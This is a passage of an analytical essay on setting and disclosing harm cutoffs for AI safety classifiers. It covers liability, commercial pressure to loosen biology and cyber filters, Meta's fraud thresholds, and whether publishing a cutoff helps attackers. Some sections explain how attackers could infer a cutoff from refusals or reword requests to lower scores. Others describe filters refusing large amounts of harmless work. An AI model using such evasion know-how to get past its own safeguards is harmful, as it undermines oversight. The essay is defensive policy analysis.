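Group appeals would make better use of a reviewer's time. Suppose 200 researchers submit refused questions about the same family of viruses, and independent reviewers judge 190 of the questions harmless. The reviewers couldn't order a looser cutoff on that evidence alone, because people with harmful requests rarely appeal. They would also have to test how many harmful requests the change would let through. If the result was acceptable, the developer would have 30 days to correct the filter or publish its reasons for not doing so.

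### Liability after a miss

Someone injured in an attack could sue the developer whose model helped the attacker. The victim would usually have to show that the attacker used the model's answer, that it made a difference and that the developer had been careless. The developer holds the chat records, and its lawyers would argue that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere.

Proving carelessness may be the hardest part, because even a well-chosen cutoff allows some harm. Some American courts use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a party is careless if it failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The B/H rule uses the same comparison. A developer that applied it correctly would therefore not be careless by Hand's test, and someone harmed by an answer the cutoff allowed would get no compensation.

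If AI liability didn't require proof of fault, people could be compensated for harm from risks they never agreed to, although they would still have to show that an AI system's answer caused the harm. Many countries already have such a rule for nuclear operators, who must pay for accidents whether or not they were careless, usually up to a limit.

Victims who sue also can't recover more than the developer has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miss could do $5 trillion of damage, the developer could pay at most $500 billion, and victims would have a one in five chance of winning. The developer would then expect to pay $100 billion on average, a fiftieth of the damage. If it used that figure as H in the B/H rule, its cutoff would be 50 times too high. Compulsory insurance or a fund that all developers pay into could cover more of the loss, but probably not all of it.

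Letting a government or a board set the cutoff could weaken liability further. US law generally protects the federal government from lawsuits over its officials' policy judgments, and a small board would have little money to pay damages. A developer would also argue that it had only followed the official cutoff. The law could still hold the developer responsible for what it controls, including the accuracy of its estimator and the honest reporting of its test results.

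### Five tests for the three deciders

The table compares the deciders as they are now, except for a custodian board with power over a cutoff, which it shows as its founders could design it.

| Test | Developer | Government | Custodian board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice for those at risk | Weak: consultation is voluntary and the company can ignore the results | Partial: citizens can vote, but people abroad can't | Partial: founders can reserve seats for affected groups, but nobody elects the members |
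| Stated reasons | Partial: Anthropic explained its caution but published no calculation for the boundary | Mixed: China published its test, but the June order gave Anthropic no specific details | Potentially strong: a charter can require published votes, reasons and dissents |
| Appeal for the refused | Weak: the company reviews its own decisions | Partial: courts are independent but slow, and a refused user may have no right to sue | Potentially strong: the board can hear group appeals if it has staff and access to the refused requests |
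| Liability after a miss | Partial: the company has money, but victims struggle to prove their case and losses may exceed its assets | Weak: the law often protects policy decisions from lawsuits | Weak: the board would have few assets, so the developer or an insurer would have to pay |
| Power to remove the decider | Weak for outsiders: shareholders and directors can replace managers, but people at risk can't | Partial: voters can remove a government, but only at elections and only in their own country | Weak by design: the protection that keeps members independent also keeps the public from removing them |

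How much each test matters depends on the harm. For insults or bad financial advice, users can switch to another product and courts can award damages, so a developer can reasonably set its own cutoff. For a weapon that could kill thousands, no payment could make up for the harm. Having a say in the decision, being given reasons for it and being able to remove whoever makes it matter more there, because they can change the cutoff before anyone dies. An elected legislature has the best claim to set the outer limit on that risk, and a custodian board is better placed to hear appeals from researchers who are denied answers under that limit.

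## Commercial pressure to loosen a cutoff

For now, developers set the cutoffs on their own systems and earn money from the answers those systems give. A false refusal hurts their business immediately, because the user can take the same question to a rival's model. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the blocks became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

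Blocks also lower the benchmark scores that developers advertise. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but in Anthropic's launch table Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Mythos scored 60.9%. On a test of computer use, Fable got zero for every task in which a safeguard stepped in.

The company may never find out that its model answered a dangerous request. Any attack could come months later, investigators might not learn which model the attacker used, and most of the victims would not be the company's customers. A manager who loosens a cutoff can see complaints fall within a week, but has no similar measure of the added risk.

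### The cutoff for a firm that bears part of the harm

The rule B/H is based on all of the harm H. Suppose the developer bears only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, fines or lost business. Its expected loss from answering is then p × s × H, and it gains by withholding only if that loss exceeds B. Its cutoff is therefore B/(sH).

If B is 1, H is 1,000,000 and s is 1%, the firm's cutoff is one in 10,000, which is 100 times laxer than the one-in-a-million cutoff that the full harm would justify. An answer exactly at the firm's cutoff brings 1 unit of benefit and 100 units of expected harm, 99 of which fall on other people.

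This version assumes the firm gains the whole benefit B. If it gains only a share b, its cutoff is bB/(sH), and a firm that captures 1% of the benefit and bears 1% of the harm again has a cutoff of one in a million. But a false refusal can cost the firm more than the answer was worth to the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer is worth $1 to the user, and that one refusal in 100 drives away a customer worth $500 to the developer. Each refusal then costs the developer $5 on average, so b is 5. With s still at 1%, the cutoff rises to one in 2,000.

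Liability raises s because the developer has to pay some of the victims. Reputation raises it too, since customers and staff may leave a company whose model helped an attacker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds that a reputation for safety may help a company attract customers, partners and talented staff. Governments can also impose costs, even when no attack has taken place. In June 2026, Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales over a research report.

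As with compensation in court, these costs can't exceed what the company is worth. For a company worth $500 billion, sH is at most $500 billion whether the harm is $5 trillion or $10 trillion, so the company has no financial reason to set a stricter cutoff for the larger catastrophe. The company's reputation also suffers only if people find out which model helped. If several models could have given the same help, people are less likely to blame the developer, so s is smaller.

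### Meta's 95% cutoff for fraudulent advertisers

The clearest figures on how a company trades revenue against misses come from social media advertising. In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents in an investigation reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud.

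If those estimates are calibrated, 19 of every 20 advertisers at the cutoff are frauds. Letting all 20 stay is better only if wrongly banning the honest one does as much harm as the 19 frauds do. People who lost their savings to the frauds would be unlikely to agree that it does, but the company would lose revenue from all 20 if it banned them.

Meta did act against suspects below the cutoff by charging them more in its advertising auctions, which should have meant they won fewer. Like a fallback, this is a middle course between banning suspects and ignoring them. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

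A February 2025 document also barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered scam ads blocked correctly as well as honest ads blocked by mistake, so the team could reach it by catching too many frauds. A false-refusal budget counts only mistaken blocks, so a filter that gets better at catching real harm doesn't use it up.

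Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The documents also suggest that Meta worked hardest on the harms it would have to pay for itself. In 2022 it told staff to focus on scams that impersonated celebrities and major brands, which risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. For those scams, s was higher. Later, executives chose to concentrate enforcement on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. One document anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. Another put revenue from the scam ads with the most legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months and recorded a decision by Meta's leaders to act only when regulation was imminent, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

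Meta was more lenient with advertisers who spent more, in effect basing their access on spending instead of trustworthiness. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

According to a December 2025 Reuters report, which the Pulitzer Prizes also reprint, a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

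Unlike Meta, which earned money directly from fraudulent advertisers, an AI developer earns almost nothing from the rare attacker. The pressure to loosen an AI filter comes from the many harmless users it blocks, so a developer can give in to that pressure without wanting a single harmful request to get through.

### Two ways to cut biology fallbacks by 85%

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that rewriting and retraining Fable 5's biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help with questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5.

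An 85% fall can come from a better classifier or a looser cutoff. The table gives invented counts for 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Launch classifier | Better classifier | Launch classifier with a looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the fallback | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless requests among them | 19,905 | 2,905 | 2,920 |
| Harmful requests among them | 95 | 95 | 80 |
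| Misses | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Both changes reduce fallbacks by exactly 85%, and users would hardly notice a difference between them, because they differ by only 15 false refusals. But the looser cutoff lets through four times as many harmful requests.

Anthropic said that its classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and it also showed the boundary moving to let more harmless requests through. It gave no miss rate for the old or new version, saying only that the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could describe a classifier that catches 95 of 100 harmful requests or one that catches 80.

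The 85% figure is also ambiguous. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If, hypothetically, such requests made up 80% of all biology fallbacks and the rest stayed the same, the total would have fallen by only 68%. The narrower description is more reassuring about misses, since elementary biology is of little use to someone building a weapon.

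Even if the whole improvement came from a better classifier, Anthropic had to decide how to use it. In the invented example, a stricter cutoff on the better classifier might have missed only 2 harmful requests and sent 6,000 requests to the fallback, which would still have been a 70% reduction in fallbacks. A company that hears mostly from blocked users has a reason to use an improvement entirely to reduce false refusals, leaving the number of missed harmful requests unchanged.

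Anthropic could settle much of the question by running both versions on the same harmful requests and publishing how many each one missed. A few hundred requests would be enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20%. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% would take a few thousand, and that rise could matter just as much if the harm were a pandemic.

### The 60% cut in cyber blocks

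When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported 60% fewer false positives from the cyber safeguards. It said this was partly because it now let the model look for software vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic had intended to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Some requests that the classifier was meant to block in July were therefore allowed two months later, without the classifier becoming any more accurate.

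Elsewhere in the same announcement, Anthropic gave 60% as the reduction in interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Interventions include justified blocks as well as false refusals. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones 40 times. If 35 of the 60 eliminated interventions were responses to vulnerability searches that the new rule allows, the more accurate classifier accounts for only 25. Anthropic did not say how much each change contributed.

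The evidence on misses is better for cyber requests than for biology. Anthropic reported in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cyber requests, meaning that they reached its top score. But a saturated test can't reveal a small rise in misses among harder requests. The score also depends on what counts as harmful, because answering a kind of request is no longer a miss once Anthropic allows it.

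Anthropic also had a reasonable case for the new rule, which lets Fable 5.1 search source code but not compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Opus 5 already allowed source-code searches, so blocking them on Fable 5.1 would have protected less than it seemed to. The rule can be sound on safety grounds and still be a response to commercial pressure. Anthropic listed the improved safeguards, a price cut and new data-retention terms as responses to customer feedback.

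### What caution cost Anthropic

Anthropic has also accepted commercial costs for safety, which suggests that it isn't interested only in short-term sales. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate paying customers. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cyber safeguards.

However, the wide block also helped sales. Anthropic had ruled out launching with weak safeguards, so without a very strict cutoff it would have had to delay the whole model. If biologists bring in 5% of a model's revenue, blocking them for two months costs 5% of that period's revenue, while delaying the launch by two months costs all of it.

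The later changes are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic made its cyber classifier stricter in June after a government order, then relaxed its biology safeguards in August and its cyber safeguards in September after users complained. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, but a developer that starts with a deliberately wide margin will mostly loosen it later whatever its motives, because nearly all its early mistakes are false refusals.

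### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Competition can also weaken safety promises. In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

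Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its stated concern was the risk to the world, but the change also protects its sales. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

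In its current policy, Anthropic promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

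The February change concerned when to build and release models, so it did not move any classifier's cutoff. The policy also sets a minimum for classifiers that doesn't depend on what rivals do. Where a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says its classifiers will be at least as hard to get past as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This leaves Anthropic free to decide which requests the classifiers should block.

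In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, so these conditions depend largely on OpenAI's own judgment.

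Williams and colleagues found that, by late 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This makes some sense, because help adds less risk if an attacker can already get it from a competitor's model.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when this is true. A developer would have to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, but rivals keep some safeguards secret. Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold that called for stronger protection. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither could do alone. And some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, whatever its rivals offer.

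Small concessions can also add up. If developers take turns releasing models and each accepts 5% more risk than the last, the risk nearly doubles after 14 releases, although no single step looks large. One careless release can instead give every other company grounds to weaken its safeguards at the same time. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline regulator would hardly let a company cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

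### Ways to resist the pressure

A developer could fix the rules for loosening a cutoff before complaints arrive. For example, it could promise to loosen a filter only if the new version catches at least as many harmful requests as the old one on the same secret test, and to publish both results. It should score each version under both the old and new definitions of harm, so that a change in the rules can't be mistaken for an improvement in the classifier. This would take little effort and would have answered most of the questions about the August and September updates. But the developer can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Anthropic does record such changes publicly, so outsiders can at least see when it drops a promise.

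Requiring approval from outside the company would make a promise harder to abandon. At Anthropic, the board of directors approves changes to the scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a member of staff approves deployment decisions. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of the company's risk reports but can't block a decision. A custodian board could block one, but if only loosening needed its approval, developers would have a reason to launch with looser cutoffs. Anthropic could accept a very broad block on biology partly because it was free to narrow it within weeks. The approval rule would therefore have to cover the cutoff at launch too, and include a fast route for later changes that pass the agreed tests.

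Liability raises s directly. If victims win compensation in only one case in five, courts could award five times the damage, so that the developer pays for the full harm on average. The Meta documents show why the size of the payment matters. A fine of $1 billion gives a company little reason to give up ads that bring in $7 billion a year. Larger awards would work best for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, such as fraud or stolen data. But a developer that pays for all the harm and earns only a tenth of the benefit would choose a cutoff ten times too strict, so heavy liability would need to be paired with a limit on false refusals.

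For catastrophes larger than any company could pay for, a common legal minimum is more promising because it doesn't depend on how much a company stands to lose. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that countries harmonise such rules, including their standards of evidence. Without that coordination, developers may concentrate on the countries where they expect regulators to act, as Meta's executives reportedly planned to do. Developers would still compete above the minimum, but most would probably settle close to it, so legislators should set it at a level of risk they would accept from every developer at once.

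## What a published cutoff gives an attacker

Suppose a developer announces that its biology filter withholds any answer with a score above 0.8. An attacker would then know the cutoff, but not whether a particular request would score 0.3 or 0.95, or which parts of the request produce that score.

Publishing a cutoff can mean revealing any of three very different things: the cutoff number, the score the harm estimator gives a particular request, or the rules behind that score. The rules include the written policy, the training examples and the classifier's weights, which are the learned values it calculates with.

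A published cutoff helps an attacker only if they can also see or predict the classifier's scores. Most users of a chat service can't, because they see only an answer, a refusal or a notice of a fallback. But if a service used a public classifier such as Qwen3Guard or WildGuard unchanged, anyone could download the classifier for free and work out the scores. Publishing that service's cutoff would help an attacker more than publishing Fable 5's, because Anthropic keeps Fable's classifiers private.

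Even an attacker who can see scores gains little from a published cutoff, because they can infer it from which requests the system answers. If a request that scores 0.78 gets an answer and one that scores 0.81 doesn't, the cutoff lies between them. A published cutoff helps most when an attacker must avoid even one refusal, perhaps because refusals lead to a review or a suspended account.

People who see no scores also learn from which requests are blocked. Within a day of Fable 5's launch, users knew that it was blocking almost all of biology, although Anthropic had published no number. Outsiders can learn more about what the filter will block from the cyber categories that Anthropic did publish, with examples of each, than they would from "0.8". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls secrecy "not a robust solution" because a rule can leak and outsiders can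 often learn it from the decisions it produces. But they learn it only approximately, and their knowledge goes out of date. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June 2026 and its biology classifier by August, and each time some earlier observations stopped being true.

### A public limit on cash deposits

The best-known case of people staying just under a public cutoff is in banking. Since the 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Depositors can know the rule, the limit and the size of their own deposit exactly. Some people with cash to hide began making several deposits of just under $10,000. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up transactions to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring.

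The law against structuring also produced false alarms. A shop may deposit $9,000 at a time because that is what it takes in, or because its insurance doesn't cover more cash on the premises. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from some small businesses on suspicion of structuring, without accusing the owners of any other crime. In 2014 it said it would generally stop doing this when the money came from a legal source.

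US banks must also report suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more, and are not allowed to tell the customer. No formula defines what is suspicious, so customers can't calculate how to avoid a report. The United States thus combines a public limit with a judgment that customers can't see.

This history supports keeping scores and weights private more than it supports hiding the cutoff. A depositor knows exactly how much she is depositing, but a chatbot user has to guess the score the system assigns. If the government had announced the $10,000 limit but measured deposits in a unit that only banks could read, far fewer people could have kept their deposits just below it.

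### Why a cutoff makes a poor secret key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military codes, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Only the key, which users can easily change, has to be secret. By the same reasoning, a developer should assume that attackers know how its filter works and build the filter to stop them anyway.

A harm estimator can't fully meet that standard, because it has nothing that works like a key. A common modern cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, a 39-digit number, and an eavesdropper who collects encrypted messages learns practically nothing about which key is in use. A cutoff given to two decimal places has about a hundred possible values, and anyone who can see scores can rule out some of those values after every answer. The classifier's weights are harder to guess, but they are the mechanism, and changing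 them means retraining the classifier. Unlike a cipher, which works correctly on every message, a classifier makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, and publishing its weights would help people find those mistakes without the developer noticing.

People in computer security have long disagreed about secrecy. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) asks when disclosure makes a system safer. Swire's announcement of the paper, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), contrasts the programmers' slogan that there is "no security through obscurity" with the military's "loose lips sink ships". One factor in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). Secrecy is very useful in surveillance, for example, because people who don't know that someone is listening can't learn from it.

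An AI filter usually reveals far more to attackers, because it responds to every request and people can easily make many attempts and compare results online. A developer could reveal less by limiting answers silently, as Anthropic did with its first limits on help with model development, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing it. Reviewing conversations after the answers are sent also reveals little to attackers, and it doesn't mislead anyone about the quality of an answer.

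Disclosure also has to help defenders. Outside programmers can find and repair flaws in published software, but a cutoff such as 0.8 on its own gives them nothing to repair. Outsiders can do more with the written rules. When Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its biology rules before it retrained the classifier, they needed to see the rules but not the cutoff.

### Designing a filter for people who know the rule

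Hardt and colleagues studied whether a classifier can stay accurate when the people it classifies know exactly how it works. In their model, a decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person can then change the information the rule uses, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so anyone facing rejection will make a change that leads to acceptance if it costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants the final decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything.

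One example in the paper is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils from homes with at least 50 books do well and that parents will buy up to 20 more to get a child in. If the school announces a cutoff of 50, a family with 30 books can buy 20 and get in. If the cutoff is 70, only families that already had at least 50 can reach it. The rule then works even though everybody knows it, but a family with 50 books has to buy 20 more just to qualify.

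A developer could allow for gaming in the same way. Suppose that 0.8 would be the right cutoff if nobody altered their requests, and that attackers are willing to put in enough effort to lower a score by up to 0.2. A cutoff of 0.6 would then stop them even if they knew it. This is one reason for a safety margin. But the system would also withhold answers to harmless requests that score from 0.6 to 0.8, since the people who send them usually don't know they need to change anything.

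Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker with enough labelled examples can get close to the best accuracy possible for a public rule if the costs of changing are "separable", meaning roughly that the cost of a change is the price of the new position minus the value of the old one. For costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In a test on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when people gamed the system only slightly and the estimated costs were wrong.

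The spam case resembles an AI filter more closely than the school case does. A spammer can make a message look more innocent by deleting its link to malicious software, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. Similarly, an attacker who wants a lower score from an AI filter has to accept a less dangerous answer if the score closely tracks danger. If the score depends mostly on wording, the attacker can lower it while giving up very little.

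Some of the model's assumptions fit AI cutoffs badly. The decision-maker has to know how hard the rule is to game, but a single new jailbreak can make gaming easy for everyone who reads about it. People in the model see the whole rule, which is much more than a published number. The model also counts wrong answers and wrong refusals equally, but wrongly answering one question about a biological weapon could do more harm than wrongly refusing thousands of harmless questions.

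### The cost of keeping people guessing

A secret rule still influences people, because they act on what they think it is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a firm that designs a rule on the assumption that people will know it, but keeps it secret. People estimate the rule from decisions about others and adapt to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. If it is positive, the firm would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

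A small error in guessing the cutoff can change many outcomes because people who adapt tend to stop just past where they think it is. In the school example, suppose every family believes the bar is 68 when it is 70. Families with 50 to 67 books buy just enough to reach 68, and families with 68 or 69 buy none. The school rejects them all, although it would have admitted them if they had known the bar. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule makes it less accurate whenever the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the error rate of the published rule.

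They tested this on 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending service, using six facts about borrowers, such as available credit and credit card use. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who had seen only a few decisions were wrongly refused. One borrower would have got her loan with her original application, but she changed it because the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, and the change got her refused.

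Hiding the rule made the firm more accurate in some of the experiments. One of the proofs also shows that, if the rule stays the same, hiding it can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse. For an AI filter that behaved like this model, secrecy would add false refusals and might prevent some misses (dangerous requests that the filter answers), but it would not cause any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy adds 1,000 false refusals and prevents 10 misses. The filter makes 990 more mistakes, but secrecy is still the better choice if a miss does more than 100 times as much harm as a false refusal.

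Honest chatbot users also lose less from secrecy than loan applicants do, because most of them just ask their question and don't tailor it to a rule. The losses would be larger for professionals who could have explained their purpose better or applied for an access tier if they had known what triggers the filter.

### Speed traps and bank tests

The economist Edward Lazear asked in 2006 whether police should announce where they will check for speeding. His model assumes that they can't watch every road. Suppose police patrol 10 miles out of 100, speeding on a mile is worth $5 to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the patrol locations are secret, a driver who speeds on any mile has a 10% chance of a fine and expects to lose $10, so nobody speeds. With a fine of $30, the expected loss is only $3, and everyone speeds everywhere. In that case, announcing the patrol locations would at least stop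 drivers from speeding on those 10 miles.

In Lazear's model, secrecy works only if the expected penalty is large enough. An AI filter checks every request automatically, and someone whose request is blocked usually just gets a refusal or a weaker AI model's answer. That penalty is too small to deter someone who badly wants the answer. Lazear's reasoning applies better to the human staff who review a small share of conversations and can close accounts or contact the police. A developer has good reason not to announce which conversations its staff will read.

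Lazear also assumes that the authority knows which behaviour is bad. A filter often can't identify it, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request. Leitner and Williams (2017) address this kind of uncertainty in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. Stress tests estimate whether a large bank would survive a severe recession. In the paper, a bank can hold a safe portfolio or a risky one, and it always prefers the risky one. The bank knows what the risky portfolio would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. The bank passes if this estimate is above a pass mark. Otherwise, it has to switch to the safe portfolio at a cost.

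The pass mark is always public, and the regulator decides only whether to reveal its estimate. Keeping the estimate secret is very close to publishing a cutoff while hiding the scores. Revealing it allows gaming, because a bank that knows it will pass invests even if the portfolio is bad for society. But a bank that doesn't know may turn down investments that would be good for society. For example, if passing earns a bank $10 million and failing costs it $30 million, it invests only when it sees at least a 75% chance of passing. Secrecy then stops a useful investment with a 60% chance of passing, along with the harmful ones.

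Revealing the model is better when the useful investments that secrecy prevents are worth more than the harmful ones it prevents. With a fixed pass mark, this is true when failing costs the bank enough. A regulator that can choose the pass mark could instead keep its model secret and make the test easier. In the 2017 version, this works if the regulator knows how much the bank wants to avoid failing, but revealing can be better if the regulator is unsure. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure can still be best even with an easier test, for instance when banks have a large appetite for risk.

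A researcher who worries that a flagged question could get her account closed resembles the cautious bank. She may stop asking legitimate questions, which will then never appear in the developer's count of false refusals. If the only consequence is a fallback, secrecy discourages her less. But chatbot users have far more chances than banks to learn a hidden rule from its results, because a user can send hundreds of requests a day, perhaps anonymously, while a bank takes one test a year under its own name.

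### What the Federal Reserve decided

Until 2018 the US Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its stress-test models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it did not reveal the models in full.

In November 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* invited the public to comment on its stress test models. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticising the programme's "limited transparency" and its lack of a meaningful appeals process. It also reports the concern that banks with insight into the models could "game the result" and lower the capital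 they have to hold.

The Fed's board finalised the changes by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said they were meant to improve transparency and public accountability and to make capital requirements less volatile. The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposal, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste de estresse*. Each year the Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. It is waiting until then so that the average includes only results from models that have been open to public comment.

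Governor Michael Barr voted against the rules, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the country relying on one that lacks credibility. The Fed expects no material change in the total capital that banks have to hold. Nobody can yet check either prediction. The Fed came to value openness more after long experience with secrecy, but the banks it tests are few, identified and closely supervised. An AI developer can't supervise its users nearly as well, so it has less reason to reveal its equivalent of the Fed's models.

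### A thousand answers below the cutoff

Some of the risk that a filter lets through doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the cutoff. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers, all below the cutoff, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A stricter cutoff only raises the number of answers needed to reach that chance. If each answer carries a one-in-a-million risk, a million answers also give about a 63% chance of harm.

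Keeping the cutoff secret does not solve this problem. The system releases all 1,000 answers whether or not the cutoff is public, and users who have never heard of the cutoff add as much to the total as those who have.

The 63% figure holds only if the risks are independent. If all the answers go to one person, and the only risk is a 0.1% chance that this person is an attacker who would succeed with any one of them, the total risk stays at 0.1%. If no two answers can both lead to harm, the risks add up to 100%. One person's answers may also be more dangerous together than separately, in which case scoring them one at a time understates the risk. A developer that doesn't know which of these cases applies can't calculate the total risk from the cutoff alone.

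### Running totals, random cutoffs and wider margins

One response is to limit the total risk across answers. Bengio and colleagues included a separate threshold for the whole deployment in their 2026 guardrail. A developer could also add up the harm probabilities of the answers each user receives and stop answering once the sum reaches an allowance. Suppose the allowance is 1% a month. A virologist who asks 30 questions a day, each with a risk of 0.02%, would use it up on the second day, while a student who asks five such questions a month would use only a tenth of it. This limit would most restrict the professionals who get the most value from the system, so verified users would need larger allowances.

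The system would also have to know who is asking. US banks must combine a customer's cash transactions in a day when they apply the $10,000 rule, and they can do so because they check identities. A chat service would have to collect identity documents and keep longer records of sensitive questions, which would reduce honest users' privacy. The allowance would also depend on accurate risk estimates. If the estimator puts every risk at a tenth of its true size, an allowance of 1% permits a true risk of about 10%. And if users could watch their allowance shrink, they could work out the score of their latest request from each drop. A developer could show them only whether the allowance is nearly used up, but honest users would then find it harder to plan their work.

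Randomising the cutoff makes the boundary harder to learn. The system could pick a value between 0.05% and 0.15% instead of always using 0.1%. Someone who knew the range could then count on an answer only below 0.05%. But random variation tends to average out over many observations, and a system that picked a new value for every request would sometimes release an answer it had just withheld. It would therefore have to keep the same value for each user for some time. Two researchers with the same question could then be treated differently for weeks, and the only explanation either could get would be chance.

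Random cutoffs don't reduce accumulated risk either, unless the developer also lowers the average cutoff. If requests are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 0.15%, the random cutoff in this example releases as many answers as a fixed cutoff of 0.1%, but the total risk is about 8% higher. This is because it withholds some answers with scores just under 0.1% and releases the same number with scores just over it.

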